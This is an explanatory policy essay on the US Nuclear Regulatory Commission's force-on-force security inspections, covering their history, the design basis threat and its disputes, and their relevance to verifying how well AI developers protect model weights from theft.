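# Nuclear Regulatory Commission Force-on-Force Inspections as a Precedent for Adversarial Security Verification

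## What is a force-on-force inspection, and what does it prove that an audit does not?

A force-on-force inspection tests the guards at a nuclear power plant. A trained team attacks the plant with simulated weapons, the guards try to stop it, and inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judge the result. The NRC, the independent federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, has run these inspections since 1991 and has tested each plant site every three years since late 2004, according to its *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. The 2026–2028 cycle is the last one the agency plans to conduct itself. After that, it intends to watch a single exercise that the plant's owner puts on, according to its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025.

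In a typical exercise, as the NRC (2013) described it in a blog post, a team in camouflage creeps toward the plant's perimeter in the dark, carrying realistic weapons that fire blanks and laser pulses. The attackers are after specific equipment, known only to them and the inspection team, which includes active-duty members of the US Special Operations Command. The guards know that an attack will come within a window of several hours, but they do not know the scenario. Everyone wears sensors that register laser hits. The attackers win if they reach all the equipment on their list and simulate destroying it before the guards stop them. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* explains that a second set of guards continues to protect the real plant during the exercise.

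### Who takes part, and what counts as winning

The company that holds the NRC's license for a plant, called the licensee, must protect it and does so with private guards. Federal rules require at least ten armed responders on duty. *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, a 2014 Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, cites industry representatives' estimate of more than 5,000 guards at 65 sites, or about 75 per site over all shifts.

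The NRC defines the strongest attacker that the guards must be able to defeat, and calls this the design basis threat. It covers the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics, and the NRC keeps the specifics secret. At a power plant, the attacker's aim is radiological sabotage, a deliberate act that could endanger the public through exposure to radiation. Two fuel facilities, in Virginia and Tennessee, handle highly enriched uranium and must also guard against its theft.

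The NRC may soon narrow its definition of radiological sabotage. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, Edwin Lyman (2026) objects to a proposed rule under which a terrorist attack that caused a meltdown as severe as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident would not count as radiological sabotage if projected public doses stayed within set limits. Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and has pressed the NRC for tougher security for more than twenty years.

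Inspectors score an exercise using target sets. A target set is the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. For example, if either of two pumps can keep a reactor cool, both belong to the set, and the attackers have to disable both. The NRC rates an exercise "effective" if the guards protect the chosen set, "marginal" if the attackers simulate the loss of only part of it, and "ineffective" if they simulate the loss of all of it. It rates an exercise "indeterminate" if an anomaly, such as a serious mistake by a referee, makes the outcome impossible to judge.

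Plants sometimes lose these exercises. Newsweek reporter Daniel Stone described one loss, at a plant in the American South in early 2009, in an account excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Flirting With Nuclear Disaster* (2011). The mock attackers broke through chain-link and barbed-wire gates and fought the guards, and the surviving attackers disabled a critical component of the plant. In a real attack, a meltdown might have followed. Stone describes the attackers as government operatives, some of them soldiers on leave, but the NRC says that the industry contracts the team, which works to NRC specifications.

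### Why an outsider cannot easily see how good the security is

Unlike a plant's owner, the NRC does not see every shift. It relies on its own inspections and on what the owner reports, and for a long time owners had to report rather little. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the arrangements in place just before the attacks of September 11, 2001. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003), owners could change their security plans without telling the NRC if they believed the change did not make the plan less effective. In their quarterly self-assessments, they had to report only the most serious problems. Between 2000 and 2002, 4 of 104 plants reported a security problem that required a follow-up inspection, and in 2001 and 2002 no plant reported any problem. NRC inspectors recorded 72 security violations in 2000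 and 2001. The owners did not necessarily lie, since the threshold for reporting was high, but a regulator reading only the self-assessments would have thought security was much better than the inspectors found it to be.

Security also costs money, and an owner who cuts it saves immediately, with no visible effect. In *The Need for Creative and Effective Nuclear Security Vulnerability Assessment and Testing*, a paper for an International Atomic Energy Agency conference, Matthew Bunn recounts how the NRC staff who ran the tests in the 1990s made this argument to their managers. They said the industry was under pressure to cut security costs, and only rigorous tests of real performance would push the other way. However, an NRC official told GAO that a plant could strengthen its defenses for a test and return to the old level afterwards. The NRC could not object, because it could hold the owner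 only to the written security plan, which did not include the extra measures.

For many hazards, a regulator can learn from experience which operators are good, because equipment such as pumps and valves fails often enough to leave a record. But attacks on nuclear plants are so rare that, as Bunn notes, a guard can serve a whole career without seeing a real threat.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a site faces a serious assault once in a thousand years on average. A plant whose guards would lose every time would still have a 97 percent chance of getting through thirty years without a disaster, compared with 100 percent for a plant whose guards would always win. An inspector could therefore learn almost nothing from thirty quiet years about which kind of plant a site is.

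A current inspection includes two mock attacks. Guards who would lose half of such fights win both about 25 percent of the time, and guards who would lose one in twenty win both about 90 percent of the time. Two wins raise the odds that a plant has the better guards by a factor of 3.6, and one or more losses lower those odds by a factor of nearly 8. These figures assume that the two fights are independent and, more doubtfully, that the mock attackers fight about as well as real ones would.

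### Checking the fence and testing the defense

Most of the NRC's security work is compliance inspection, in which inspectors check that the measures the rules require are in place. Of the 162 security inspections the agency carried out in 2025, 18 were force-on-force. According to GAO, inspectors on an ordinary visit before 2001 interviewed supervisors about how to recognize drug use, watched guards search people and vehicles at the gates, checked the screening equipment, read event logs and sampled changes to the security plan.

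A performance test checks whether a defense works when someone attacks it. The two kinds of inspection overlap, because compliance inspectors also ran a small performance test when they set off the intrusion alarms to see whether they worked. But no compliance visit includes an opponent who studies the whole defense and looks for a way around it.

Bunn gives the example of a test at a nuclear weapons storage site in Europe. While preparing, the mock attackers noticed that the guards kept their weapons in a separate building across the road. When the exercise began, the attackers drove a dump truck into the site at high speed and emptied a load of sand in front of the armory door. The site had guards and weapons for them, which is what a checklist would cover, but it took attackers who were trying to win to notice that one truck could keep the guards from their weapons.

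Every power plant needed an NRC-approved security plan before it could operate, so each had a defense that met the requirements on paper. GAO reviewed the reports of all 80 test visits that the NRC made between 1991 and 2001. In 35 of them, according to the reports, the plant defended itself only at the level its approved plan called for, and the attackers won at least one exercise in 19 of those 35 (54 percent). In the other 45, the owner had added guards, training, barriers or defensive positions for the test, and the attackers won at least one exercise in 10 (22 percent). The attackers did not use all the capabilities in the design basis threat. The official in charge of the program told GAO that using all of them would have produced too many defeats and might have led to the program's abolition.

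The same NRC official or a colleague (GAO does not name its sources) said that 52 of the first 55 visits involved more guards than the plan provided for, and that the reports often left this out. If that is right, at most 28 of the 80 visits took place at planned guard strength, and at least 7 of the 35 visits in the first group belong in the other group. That makes the comparison between 54 and 22 percent less reliable. It does not make the plants look better, though, because some of the plants that lost in the first group may have had extra guards.

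A plant could have lost one of these tests because its security plan was bad or because its guards carried out a good plan badly. Reading the plan would have been a poor way to detect the first problem and could not have detected the second. In early 2026, NRC staff wrote to the agency's commissioners that exercises still reveal weaknesses that are hard to see in security plans and other documents, even at plants that have been through many earlier inspections. For example, after watching guards move and pick targets under simulated attack, inspectors advised owners on how to avoid shooting their own people. In 2025, the NRC rated the plant's defense as lost in 2 of the 33 exercises and rated 1 exercise as marginal.

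Compliance inspections catch things that a mock attack would miss. At one plant, an NRC inspector found a guard who had been asleep on duty for more than half an hour. At another, while a guard was the only protection for an area, he falsified logs to show checks of doors and barriers that he had never made. Neither is likely to happen during an exercise, because the owner knows the date weeks or months ahead and the guards are expecting an attack. An exercise also covers only one scenario at one moment, as Bunn says. Winning it is good evidence that the guards can beat that attack when they are ready for one, but much weaker evidence of how they would perform on an ordinary day.

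The problem in the sleeping guard's case was the NRC's response. It treated the lapse as a minor violation because nobody had attacked during the nap and inspectors had not found guards at the plant asleep more than twice in the past year. It then rated the plant as meeting its security objectives. The first reason would excuse almost any lapse, since attacks almost never happen.

### The same problem with AI model weights

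The weights of a trained AI model raise the same difficulty. They are a very large set of numbers that the developer produces through long and expensive computation. Anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable computers, outside the developer's control and without its safeguards. A government that wanted developers to protect their weights would be dealing with companies that know their own networks far better than any inspector, and for which tight security is expensive and slows research. A record free of thefts would be hard to interpret, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Auditors can confirm that a developer has the access controls and encryption that a standard requires, but this does not show whether those measures would stop a skilled and patient thief. The nuclear program is a regulator's long-running attempt to answer that kind of question about private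 companies.

How much of the NRC's program is worth copying for AI depends first on how it went. That means asking why the NRC began attacking the plants it regulates, why Congress made this a legal duty, who decided how strong the attacker should be, and who could play the attacker without favoring the owner. It also means asking whether the mock attacks resemble real ones closely enough for the results to mean much, whether plants have improved under them, and why the NRC is now handing them over to the owners. AI differs in that the thing at risk is a file and the attacker may never come near the building. Financial regulators and others already have experience with authorized attacks on computer systems, and a regulator of AI developers would have to work out what a test of protection for model weights should consist of and who should run it.

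## How did the program begin, and why did Congress write it into law?

The NRC began staging mock attacks on nuclear plants in 1991, on its own initiative, when the Gulf War had raised fears of terrorism. The plants' owners agreed to take part. NRC managers ended the program in 1998, but the agency's chairman revived it about six weeks later. By 2001 the NRC was preparing to let owners run the exercises themselves. Congress first required the mock attacks by law in 2005.

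### How the first program worked

In 1977, federal auditors concluded that nuclear plants could not repel well-armed intruders with inside knowledge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Drops Anti-Terrorist Tests at Nuclear Plants* (1998). The NRC later sent teams to check whether the plants' security worked in practice. Starting in 1991, it replaced those visits with the Operational Safeguards Response Evaluation (OSRE), in which guards had to fight off mock attackers.

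NRC staff described the program to the agency's five commissioners at a public meeting, recorded in the NRC's *Briefing on Safeguards Performance Assessment* (1999). An OSRE team had seven or eight people: one or two inspectors from the NRC's regional office, three people from headquarters and three contractors who knew how armed assaults work. The plant's owner had at least six months' notice and drew up the target sets, which the NRC team reviewed. The contractors then worked through possible attacks with the plant's security staff in tabletop drills, looking for the weakest points. Each visit covered four target sets.

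The owner also supplied the attackers, usually off-duty guards, guards from another company's plant, or managers. The NRC's own records contradict Lyman's recollection that the agency provided the mock adversary force and chose the scenarios itself. In a letter to Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts who had been pressing the agency about the program, the NRC (1999) stated that it and its contractor "never ran the drills" and attended only as observers. OSRE was therefore less independent of the owners than its defenders later suggested. The NRC contributed expert help in planning the attack and made its own judgment of who had won.

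The Los Angeles Times described the program as a three-man operation costing $90,000 a year. It could reach each plant only about once every eight years, so a guard could be hired and leave between visits.

### What the 47 percent meant

By 1998 OSRE teams had visited 57 of the 68 plant sites. According to Lyman, 27 of the 57, or 47 percent, could not stop the mock attackers from reaching their goal of causing a meltdown. The figure originally came from David Orrik, a former Navy SEAL who led the OSRE team and had been on nearly all of its visits.

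In its letter to Markey, the NRC confirmed that the visits had found "weaknesses" at 27 plants, but wrote that only some of these involved a failure to keep attackers away from vital equipment. Two days later, at the meeting with the commissioners, Orrik said that attackers at those 27 plants had reached and simulated destroying a critical target set about 40 times. His superior, Richard Rosano, disagreed that the weaknesses were significant at so many plants. After rereading the reports with help from regional inspectors, Rosano put the share of plants with significant vulnerabilities at 6 or 7 percent, which would be about four plants.

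Orrik and Rosano were measuring different things. Under the guidelines Orrik had been given, the plant lost if the attackers realistically reached a target set and simulated destroying it. Rosano also considered what might have happened next, since operators could have used other equipment to keep the reactor cool. Orrik conceded that some losses would very likely not have led to a large release of radiation, but said others inevitably would have.

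The 47 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how many plants would have melted down, and Lyman's wording is too strong. The figure is a better measure than Rosano's of how often the guards lost, which is what the exercises were testing. It probably still makes the guards look better than they were, because plants used on average 80 percent more personnel than their security plans called for, according to a memo by Orrik that the Los Angeles Times obtained, and the attackers never had all the capabilities in the design basis threat.

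A later count by GAO is hard to reconcile with Orrik's. GAO reviewed 80 reports on visits up to September 2001 and found that the attackers won at least one exercise on 29 visits, or 36 percent. If 27 of those losses had happened by 1998, as Orrik counted, plants would have lost on only 2 of the 23 later visits. Plants may have improved, and from 1999 the NRC gave them credit for what their operators could do to save the reactor. But a drop from 47 to 9 percent is large enough to suggest that GAO did not count some of the early visits that Orrik had counted as losses.

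### Why the NRC stopped, and who objected

At the time, the NRC did not consider a plant that lost an OSRE exercise to have broken any rule. The main security regulation began with a general duty to protect the plant against the design basis threat, then listed specific measures such as barriers, alarms and guards. Since the early 1980s, NRC staff had treated a plant with an approved security plan covering the listed measures as having also met the general duty. When a plant lost, the NRC could point out the weakness but issued no violations. According to the agency, the owners fixed every weakness it identified.

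This made the program hard to defend inside the agency. Owners were spending money to pass a test that no regulation mentioned. The Los Angeles Times reported that preparing for a single visit could cost a plant between $140,000 and $800,000, and Rosano told the paper that some companies doubted the NRC had the authority to ask for it. The official reasons the NRC gave Markey for ending the program were its shrinking budget and its aim of reducing unnecessary burden on owners. It argued that ordinary inspections and the owners' own audits would continue, so it could use the effort for the remaining 11 plants elsewhere. Since the program cost the NRC so little, the burden on owners was probably the more important reason.

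The NRC's reactor office proposed ending OSRE as part of the 1998 budget, and senior managers approved the cut. The commissioners then approved the budget, but nobody had drawn their attention to the cut, and they never voted on it separately.

NRC employees who disagree with a decision can file a formal dissent, which managers must have a panel review. According to an index of the documents published by the NRC (2024), Orrik filed one on August 7, 1998, and three security specialists from the regional office near Dallas filed another two weeks later. Orrik argued that the NRC had no other program that tested plants against terrorists. Plant security managers had told him that they could not justify paying for threat analysis and training for whole shifts without the prospect of another visit. The three specialists wrote that the agency and the industry had placed profits ahead of public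 safety.

*Ad-Hoc Review Panel Report on the Differing Professional View* (Gillespie, Ten Eyck and Beach, 1998) largely accepted the dissenters' view that most plants complied with their security plans but could not necessarily defend themselves against the design basis threat. The staff had known this for years, and in 1996 all four regional offices had asked for changes to the rules. Unlike the dissenters, however, the panel recommended ending OSRE until the NRC had settled what the rules required. It reasoned that if the improvements owners made for OSRE went beyond the rules, the NRC might be imposing new requirements on existing plants without the analysis its own procedures required. The recommendation was legally consistent, but it would have removed the test that had exposed the gap between compliance and effective defense, with no date for closing that gap.

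The dissenters leaked their concerns to the press, according to Lyman, and the Los Angeles Times ran a story on November 3, 1998, about a month after the exercises had stopped. The next day the NRC (1998) said such reports were misleading because other security inspections were continuing. On November 10 Chairman Shirley Jackson ordered the staff to reinstate the program immediately, starting with the 11 plants that had never had a visit (NRC, 1998).

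Some in the industry supported OSRE. Jack Wallace, who managed security at the San Onofre plant in California, told the Los Angeles Times that the program was excellent and that its recommendations had improved the plant. San Onofre hired consultants to run its own mock attacks, but Wallace compared these to practice sessions and OSRE to "the big game." The NRC team ran five or six scenarios where the plant might run one or two, and it brought an outsider's perspective.

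### The plan to let owners test themselves

Jackson's order saved the exercises only temporarily. In January 1999, an NRC task force that included some of the dissenters proposed a replacement. A new regulation would require owners to run small drills every quarter and a larger exercise every two years, and to fix any vulnerabilities these exposed. NRC inspectors would observe, but the full team, including contractors, would attend only selected exercises.

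The plan had a good argument behind it, since guards who practice every three months should be better prepared than guards who get ready for one visit in eight years. The new regulation would also have given the NRC the legal basis it lacked. Rosano estimated that smaller teams would let the agency see twice as many exercises with the same staff.

Orrik filed a second dissent in February 1999, calling the recommendations weak and noncommittal. Lyman quotes Orrik as saying that the approach meant a "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford." An owner that designs the attack, supplies the attackers and pays for any repairs has reasons to make the attack easy. By the May meeting, Orrik had changed his position and told the commissioners that the revised proposals were reasonable and responsible, provided the NRC carried them out. He still thought that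 the industry was not ready to do the job alone, and that the NRC had to be present until it was. Lyman presents Orrik as an opponent of the plan and does not mention the change.

It remained unclear how often the NRC would attend the exercises. Sam Collins, who ran the reactor office, told the commissioners that the agency might set the standards and let owners conduct and review their own exercises, which the NRC "may or may not confirm." Jackson objected that the staff could not look once and stay away for twenty years. After the meeting, the NRC instructed its staff to recommend how often inspectors should attend. The commissioners approved the plan in June, according to *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 1999). Owners would have to identify target sets, develop a strategy to protect them and exercise it periodically, subject to NRC inspection and observation.

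Besides objecting to the cost, the industry argued at the May meeting that OSRE raised standards without anyone deciding to raise them. Ralph Beedle of the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, and John McGaha of Entergy, which owned several plants, said that a plant would learn what had gone wrong at the previous one, hire a consultant and add defenses, which the next plant would copy. Beedle showed the commissioners photographs of gun turrets inside a plant's fence, and of a locked gate with the combination posted beside the keypad so that staff could get through but attackers would lose ten seconds. Orrik replied that his criteria had never changed. Collins thought standards had crept up somewhat anyway, because owners went to great lengths to avoid the embarrassment of losing.

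McGaha and Beedle wanted the NRC to reconsider the design basis threat before it continued the exercises. They asked whether guards had to stop attackers or only delay them until the police arrived, and whether plants needed full strength every day or only when the government saw a higher threat. Some commissioners sympathized. Edward McGaffigan pointed out that chemical plants were soft targets and that European regulators were astonished by the number of guards at American reactors. Orrik answered that since 1978 the NRC had assumed an attack would come without warning.

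Meanwhile, OSRE continued under modified rules. NRC staff said in 1999 that owners could now use only the guards promised in their security plans, although GAO dates the ban on extra guards to November 2000. Backup guards had to respond from wherever they were when the exercise began, even the cafeteria. The staff also planned a change that would help the owners. Instead of asking whether attackers could damage the reactor core, they would ask whether the damage would release radiation above a set limit. The NRC's 2026 proposal on radiological sabotage relies on a similar distinction.

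The new regulation was going to take about three years to write. In the meantime, the NRC and the industry worked on a voluntary version of the owner-run program. According to Lyman, the agency was on course to adopt the industry's approach when the attacks of September 11, 2001 made it politically untenable.

### From September 11 to the 2005 law

After the September 11 attacks, the NRC suspended both OSRE and its annual security inspections, and had its staff work on getting plants to add protection. On October 6, 2001, it advised owners to consider adding guards immediately. In February 2002, it turned much of its advice into binding orders and gave owners until the end of August to comply. The NRC (2002) told the Senate that the orders were a way to put the new measures into an established regulatory framework. In April 2003, it also required plants to be able to defeat a stronger attacker.

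For more than a year after September 11, when the threat seemed greatest, the NRC did not test whether guards could defeat an attack. It began pilot exercises in January 2003 and had held five by that September. GAO then recommended that the NRC restore the program promptly, make force-on-force exercises mandatory and hold them more often, using trained attackers and the full capabilities of the design basis threat. The NRC objected that GAO was describing the program as it had been before September 11. GAO replied that there was no formal new program to examine.

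The NRC relaunched the exercises in November 2004 and began visiting every plant at least once every three years, roughly three times as often as under OSRE. The agency also brought in a standing team of mock attackers, drawn from the guards of many plants and trained to NRC standards.

By the time Congress acted, the NRC was already doing most of what the law would require, so the Congressional Research Service describes the Energy Policy Act of 2005 as having codified the program. Before the law, the agency ran the program by choice and could end it by choice, as its managers had in 1998 through a line in a budget. Lyman credits Markey, who had questioned Jackson about the cancellation seven years earlier, with getting the provision through.

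### What the law requires

Section 651 of the act added section 170D to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the law under which the NRC regulates nuclear plants. *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), a paper from the NRC's senior staff manager to the commissioners, quotes the main clauses of section 170D. Those clauses closely match the complaints about OSRE.

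The law requires the NRC to evaluate security at the plants at least once every three years and to include force-on-force exercises in the evaluation. The NRC could therefore no longer leave eight years between exercises or quietly cancel them again. The Department of Energy's rules still called for more frequent exercises, one every year at its nuclear facilities, according to GAO. The law makes the NRC responsible for the evaluation but does not explicitly state who must organize the exercises. That became important in 2026, when the commissioners granted the NEI's request to have the agency observe exercises that owners conduct. Lyman calls the request legally dubious.

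The exercises must simulate threats in accordance with the design basis threat "to the maximum extent practicable." This makes it hard to justify deliberately leaving out some of the attackers' capabilities, as OSRE had done. The clause allows for practical limits, such as not being able to set off real explosives beside a working reactor. Because the exercise is tied to the NRC's definition of the threat, a weak definition would produce a weak test that still complied with the law. Congress separately ordered the NRC to revise that definition.

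The NRC must also "mitigate any potential conflict of interest that could influence the results" of an exercise, but only as it "determines to be necessary and appropriate." The agency therefore does not have to eliminate conflicts, and it decides how much mitigation is enough. Congress left in place the new team of plant guards, whose manager also guarded many of the plants, rather than requiring attackers who did not work for the industry. The NRC has barred team members from attacking the plants where they work.

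Finally, the NRC must report the results to Congress every year, in a classified and an unclassified version. In 1998 outsiders had learned about the losses from a leaked memo, and the NRC offered Markey only a closed briefing on the reports. The public still sees much less than Congress does. As of 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service, the NRC announced only whether any violations found in a security inspection were of low or higher significance. NRC staff had proposed releasing more, but the commissioners rejected the idea on a 2–2 vote in January 2009. Supporters of the existing policy argued that details could help terrorists.

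## How strong an attacker must a plant be able to stop?

In every exercise, the mock attackers may not use more people, explosives or weapons than the design basis threat includes. The NRC made the attacker stronger in 1994, a year after the bombing of the World Trade Center, and again in 2003, after September 11. The 2003 version left out two weapons that the NRC's threat analysts wanted to include. The NRC's latest proposal, from June 2026, would keep the same attacker but loosen the requirements for what the guards have to prevent.

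### What is public and what is secret

The public part is about a page of federal regulations, 10 CFR 73.1, available online as eCFR's *Purpose and scope*. The attackers have military training, are willing to kill or die, and know the plant well enough to find the equipment they need to destroy. They can come as one group or several, through one entry point or many. They carry automatic weapons with silencers, explosives and incapacitating agents, and can arrive by land or water. Someone inside the plant may help them by passing on information, or by disabling alarms and joining the fight. Plants must also be ready for a bomb in a vehicle or boat, a cyberattack and a threat from their own staff.

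The number of attackers, the size of the bomb and the exact weapons are secret. The NRC puts them in "adversary characteristics documents," which it shows only to people who have clearance and need the details for their work. *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the NRC notice that introduced the current rule, classed these documents as guidance, so the agency can update them without a public rulemaking as long as they stay within the rule's published wording.

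The rule does not specify how many attackers a plant must be able to stop. The previous rule referred to "several persons" and a "small group," but the NRC deleted both phrases in 2007, so the text would now allow a secret number of six or sixty. Critics of the industry accused the agency of making rules in secret. The industry wanted the documents containing the number incorporated into the rule, which would give it a formal say in changes to them. The NRC answered that people could comment on how many attackers there should be without knowing the current number, and that some had.

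A second threat, covering theft, applies to the two fuel facilities that hold highly enriched uranium, which the NRC calls Category I facilities. The published wording for theft is almost identical to the wording for sabotage, and the NRC keeps the differences classified. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), an audit of how the NRC wrote the 2003 version, reports that the theft threat is more demanding. NRC officials told the auditors that stolen weapons material could do far more harm than a sabotaged reactor, and that thieves have to fight their way out as well as in, whereas saboteurs willing to die only have to get in.

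In testimony to a House subcommittee, Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, rejected the argument about escape (*Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*). She said that suicidal attackers could set off an improvised nuclear device inside a weapons facility. They would not need to escape, so there would be no reason to expect a smaller or worse-armed group at a reactor. The objection seems right to me, but the difference in consequences is still a good reason to protect weapons material more strictly.

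Reactor owners do not have to guard against theft, since spent fuel is bulky, hot and highly radioactive. In 2005 the NRC let Duke Energy test four fuel assemblies containing plutonium at its Catawba plant. Legally, the plutonium should have required Duke to guard against theft, but the NRC waived several of the theft requirements, partly because each assembly was more than 12 feet long and weighed about 1,500 pounds.

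### How the NRC decides what to include

The NRC's threat assessment staff read reports from the intelligence agencies, since the NRC does not collect intelligence, and advise the commissioners twice a year on whether the threat has changed. In 1999 they began developing a screening procedure, which they used for the 2003 version of the design basis threat.

When terrorists somewhere use a weapon that is not in the design basis threat, the staff decide whether to recommend adding it. They drop it if a foreign army would be more likely to use it than a terrorist group. Otherwise they look at who used it, how often, how easily others could buy it, and whether the target was as well guarded as a nuclear plant. A weapon that has appeared in a stable country counts for more than one that appears only in civil wars, because attackers in the United States would find it harder to gather equipment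 unnoticed than attackers in a civil war. The staff may ask intelligence agencies for more information before deciding. Other federal agencies, states and the industry comment on the proposed change, and the commissioners then decide by majority vote.

Setting the number of attackers takes more guesswork. The staff chose a figure within the size range of most known terrorist cells worldwide, and NRC later described a statistical analysis of hundreds of attacks, including a few unusually large ones. The staff considered a higher number but reasoned that a bigger group was more likely to be caught before attacking. They also assumed that several cells would not necessarily converge on one plant, as four teams had struck on September 11.

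Members of the public asked why plants did not have to face 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on September 11. The NRC cited a government terrorism report that counted the hijackings as four separate attacks, but it acknowledged that the FBI had counted them as one. The count seems to matter little, because the four teams prepared inside the United States without being stopped and could have chosen a single target. However, the intelligence and law enforcement officials GAO interviewed had no information that contradicted the NRC's number. They stressed how little anyone knew about the threat to nuclear plants.

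### From hand-held weapons to truck bombs and cyberattacks

*Public Citizen v. NRC* (Hall and Thomas, 2009), a federal appeals court ruling on the current rule, recounts the rule's history. The NRC wrote the first version in 1977 on its own initiative. That version covered attackers with hand-held weapons and possibly inside information.

In 1993 a vehicle broke into the grounds of a nuclear plant, and terrorists bombed the World Trade Center. The NRC responded in 1994 by adding a vehicle bomb to the threat that plants must be able to stop and ordering them to install barriers. It described the change as a prudent addition to the "adequate protection" of the public that the Atomic Energy Act requires. A court had ruled in 1987 that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, but may when it adds further protection, so the agency weighed the cost of the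 barriers against their benefits.

The orders of April 2003 raised the number of attackers, lengthened the list of weapons and increased the size of the vehicle bomb. Owners had until October 29, 2004, to comply. Plants already had a ring of barriers far enough out to protect vital equipment from the 1994 bomb. Because of the bigger bomb, they built a second ring farther out, using concrete blocks or, at one site, boulders weighing up to 7 tons. The NEI told GAO that the industry had spent more than $1.2 billion on security since September 11.

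In 2005 Congress ordered the NRC to revise, by regulation, the threat that plants must defend against and to consider twelve factors, including suicide attacks, large coordinated teams and attacks from the air. The agency published the revised rule in March 2007. It put the general features of the 2003 orders into the public rule, made cyberattack an explicit part of the threat, and required plants to be ready for several groups attacking from different directions. This time it declared the requirements necessary for adequate protection, so cost could not legally justify weakening the threat.

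### What the industry and the commissioners took out

GAO's auditors traced what changed at each stage by comparing the draft that the NRC circulated in January 2003, the industry's written comments, the staff's recommendations that April and the version the commissioners approved. They also read the commissioners' votes and interviewed three of the four who had taken part.

| Feature of the attack | Staff recommendation, April 2003 | Commissioners' decision |
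|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Higher than before | Accepted |
| Vehicle bomb | Bigger than before, but smaller than in the January draft | Accepted |
| Weapons | Longer list, without several weapons to which the NEI had objected | Removed two more |
| Insider who joins the attack | Included despite the NEI's objection | Kept, with credit for screening and monitoring employees |
| Weight each attacker carries | Based on the staff's professional judgment | Reduced |

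The vehicle bomb is the most awkward case for the NRC. The NEI argued that a bomb the size of the one in the draft was improbable, that police would probably detect it, and that some sites lacked the land to keep it far enough away. The staff then cut the bomb to the size the NEI had proposed, explaining that terrorists had rarely used bigger ones. One commissioner preferred the original size and suggested exempting the sites that were too small, which would have avoided lowering the standard at every plant because some lacked land.

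The NEI also objected to particular weapons. One would have made the plants' bullet-resistant shielding obsolete. Another would have cost $1 million to $7 million per site to defend against, plus up to $2 million a year. The staff removed several of these weapons, saying terrorists had seldom used them, but kept one that they called a staple of terrorist arsenals since the 1970s. They also kept the violent insider, although the NEI estimated that the extra personnel for that threat would cost $5 million per site per year.

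So the staff did not simply do what the industry wanted. NRC officials told GAO that they made the changes because of further analysis of the intelligence, not because of the industry's objections. GAO replied that the intelligence had not changed, and that the people analyzing the threat had at the same time been hearing from companies what it would cost to meet it. The NRC said it had done both at once only to save time after September 11. It is hard to tell from documents alone whether the companies persuaded the staff or pressured them. The final bomb size may have been reasonable, since officials at the NRC and the Department of Energy said that most terrorist vehicle bombs were smaller.

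The commissioners' own cuts are harder to defend. They removed two weapons from the staff's list, including the "staple" weapon, although the staff had strong evidence for both. One had turned up in weapons caches inside the United States, and the other was easy to obtain and appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The commissioners gave no reason in the memorandum recording the decision. In written comments on their votes, one commissioner described the weapons as typical of an "enemy of the United States," against which plants do not have to defend. Another agreed that their use had become more likely but asked whether private guards could reasonably be expected to defend against them. A third favored including them and told GAO that defenses against one of them were affordable.

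GAO did not name the weapons. Brian identified them as rocket-propelled grenades and .50-caliber rifles with armor-piercing rounds, and said that the vote had been 3 to 1. The identification was partly an inference from GAO's descriptions, but it fits them well. If it is right, the main remedy would have been stronger shielding against the rifles and screens that set off the grenades early, which Brian said were relatively inexpensive, rather than better guns for the guards.

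### What can anyone reasonably ask of private guards?

The NRC's standard is that the design basis threat should be the largest threat that a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend against. Some limit is necessary because private guards cannot own anti-aircraft missiles, and the law restricts their tactics as well as their weapons. In 2003 the commissioners clarified that guards must stop attackers from destroying vital equipment but do not have to "defeat" them, since that might require going on the offensive.

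But the commissioners never defined "reasonably." GAO found that individual commissioners had used different criteria and recommended that they write down which factors count and how much. It also recommended that a separate office handle the industry's comments, so that the threat analysts would not have to. The NRC neither agreed nor disagreed. It wrote that it had gone back to finishing its analysis before consulting the industry, that the voting records explained the decisions well enough, and that detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners' judgment. GAO answered that the general criteria it was asking for would leave room for judgment but make the decisions easier to check. Being able to check decisions seems especially important when the public cannot see them.

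The missing definition also makes it hard to tell whether cost played a part. Public Citizen, the advocacy group that brought the court case, argued that "reasonable" was a way of limiting protection by cost, which would be illegal. The NRC denied in 2007 that cost defined the threat, but added that it might consider the relative costs of different ways to comply when it wrote the secret documents that specify weapons and ammunition. The 2003 record also suggests that cost mattered. One commissioner mentioned affordability, and the commission as a whole told the staff to study the cost of defending against one of the two weapons it had removed.

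The Department of Energy's design basis threat for its own nuclear sites suggests that the NRC could have asked for more. For sites where the main danger is radiological sabotage, as at a power plant, the department used intelligence similar to the NRC's and also based the number of attackers on the size of terrorist cells. But it included several weapons that the NRC left out, some of which the NRC's staff had considered and dropped. GAO judged that adding such weapons would have required power plants to take substantial extra security measures.

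NRC officials told GAO that the two agencies' threats were not comparable, but they were talking about the department's nuclear weapons facilities, which must defend against an even stronger threat. That does not explain why the department's sabotage threat differs from the NRC's. I think Brian made the opposite mistake by saying that the department required protection against three times as many attackers, a figure that probably refers to the weapons facilities. Brian also pointed out that private guards protect the department's sites, so the use of private guards cannot be the reason for the NRC's shorter list.

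### Enemies of the United States and attacks from the air

Plant owners do not have to protect against attacks by an "enemy of the United States," including a foreign government. This rule dates from 1967, when people feared that Cuba might attack a reactor in Florida. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, argued that nobody could practicably design a reactor to withstand every modern weapon, and that the armed forces protect reactors along with the rest of the country. A federal court upheld the rule in 1968.

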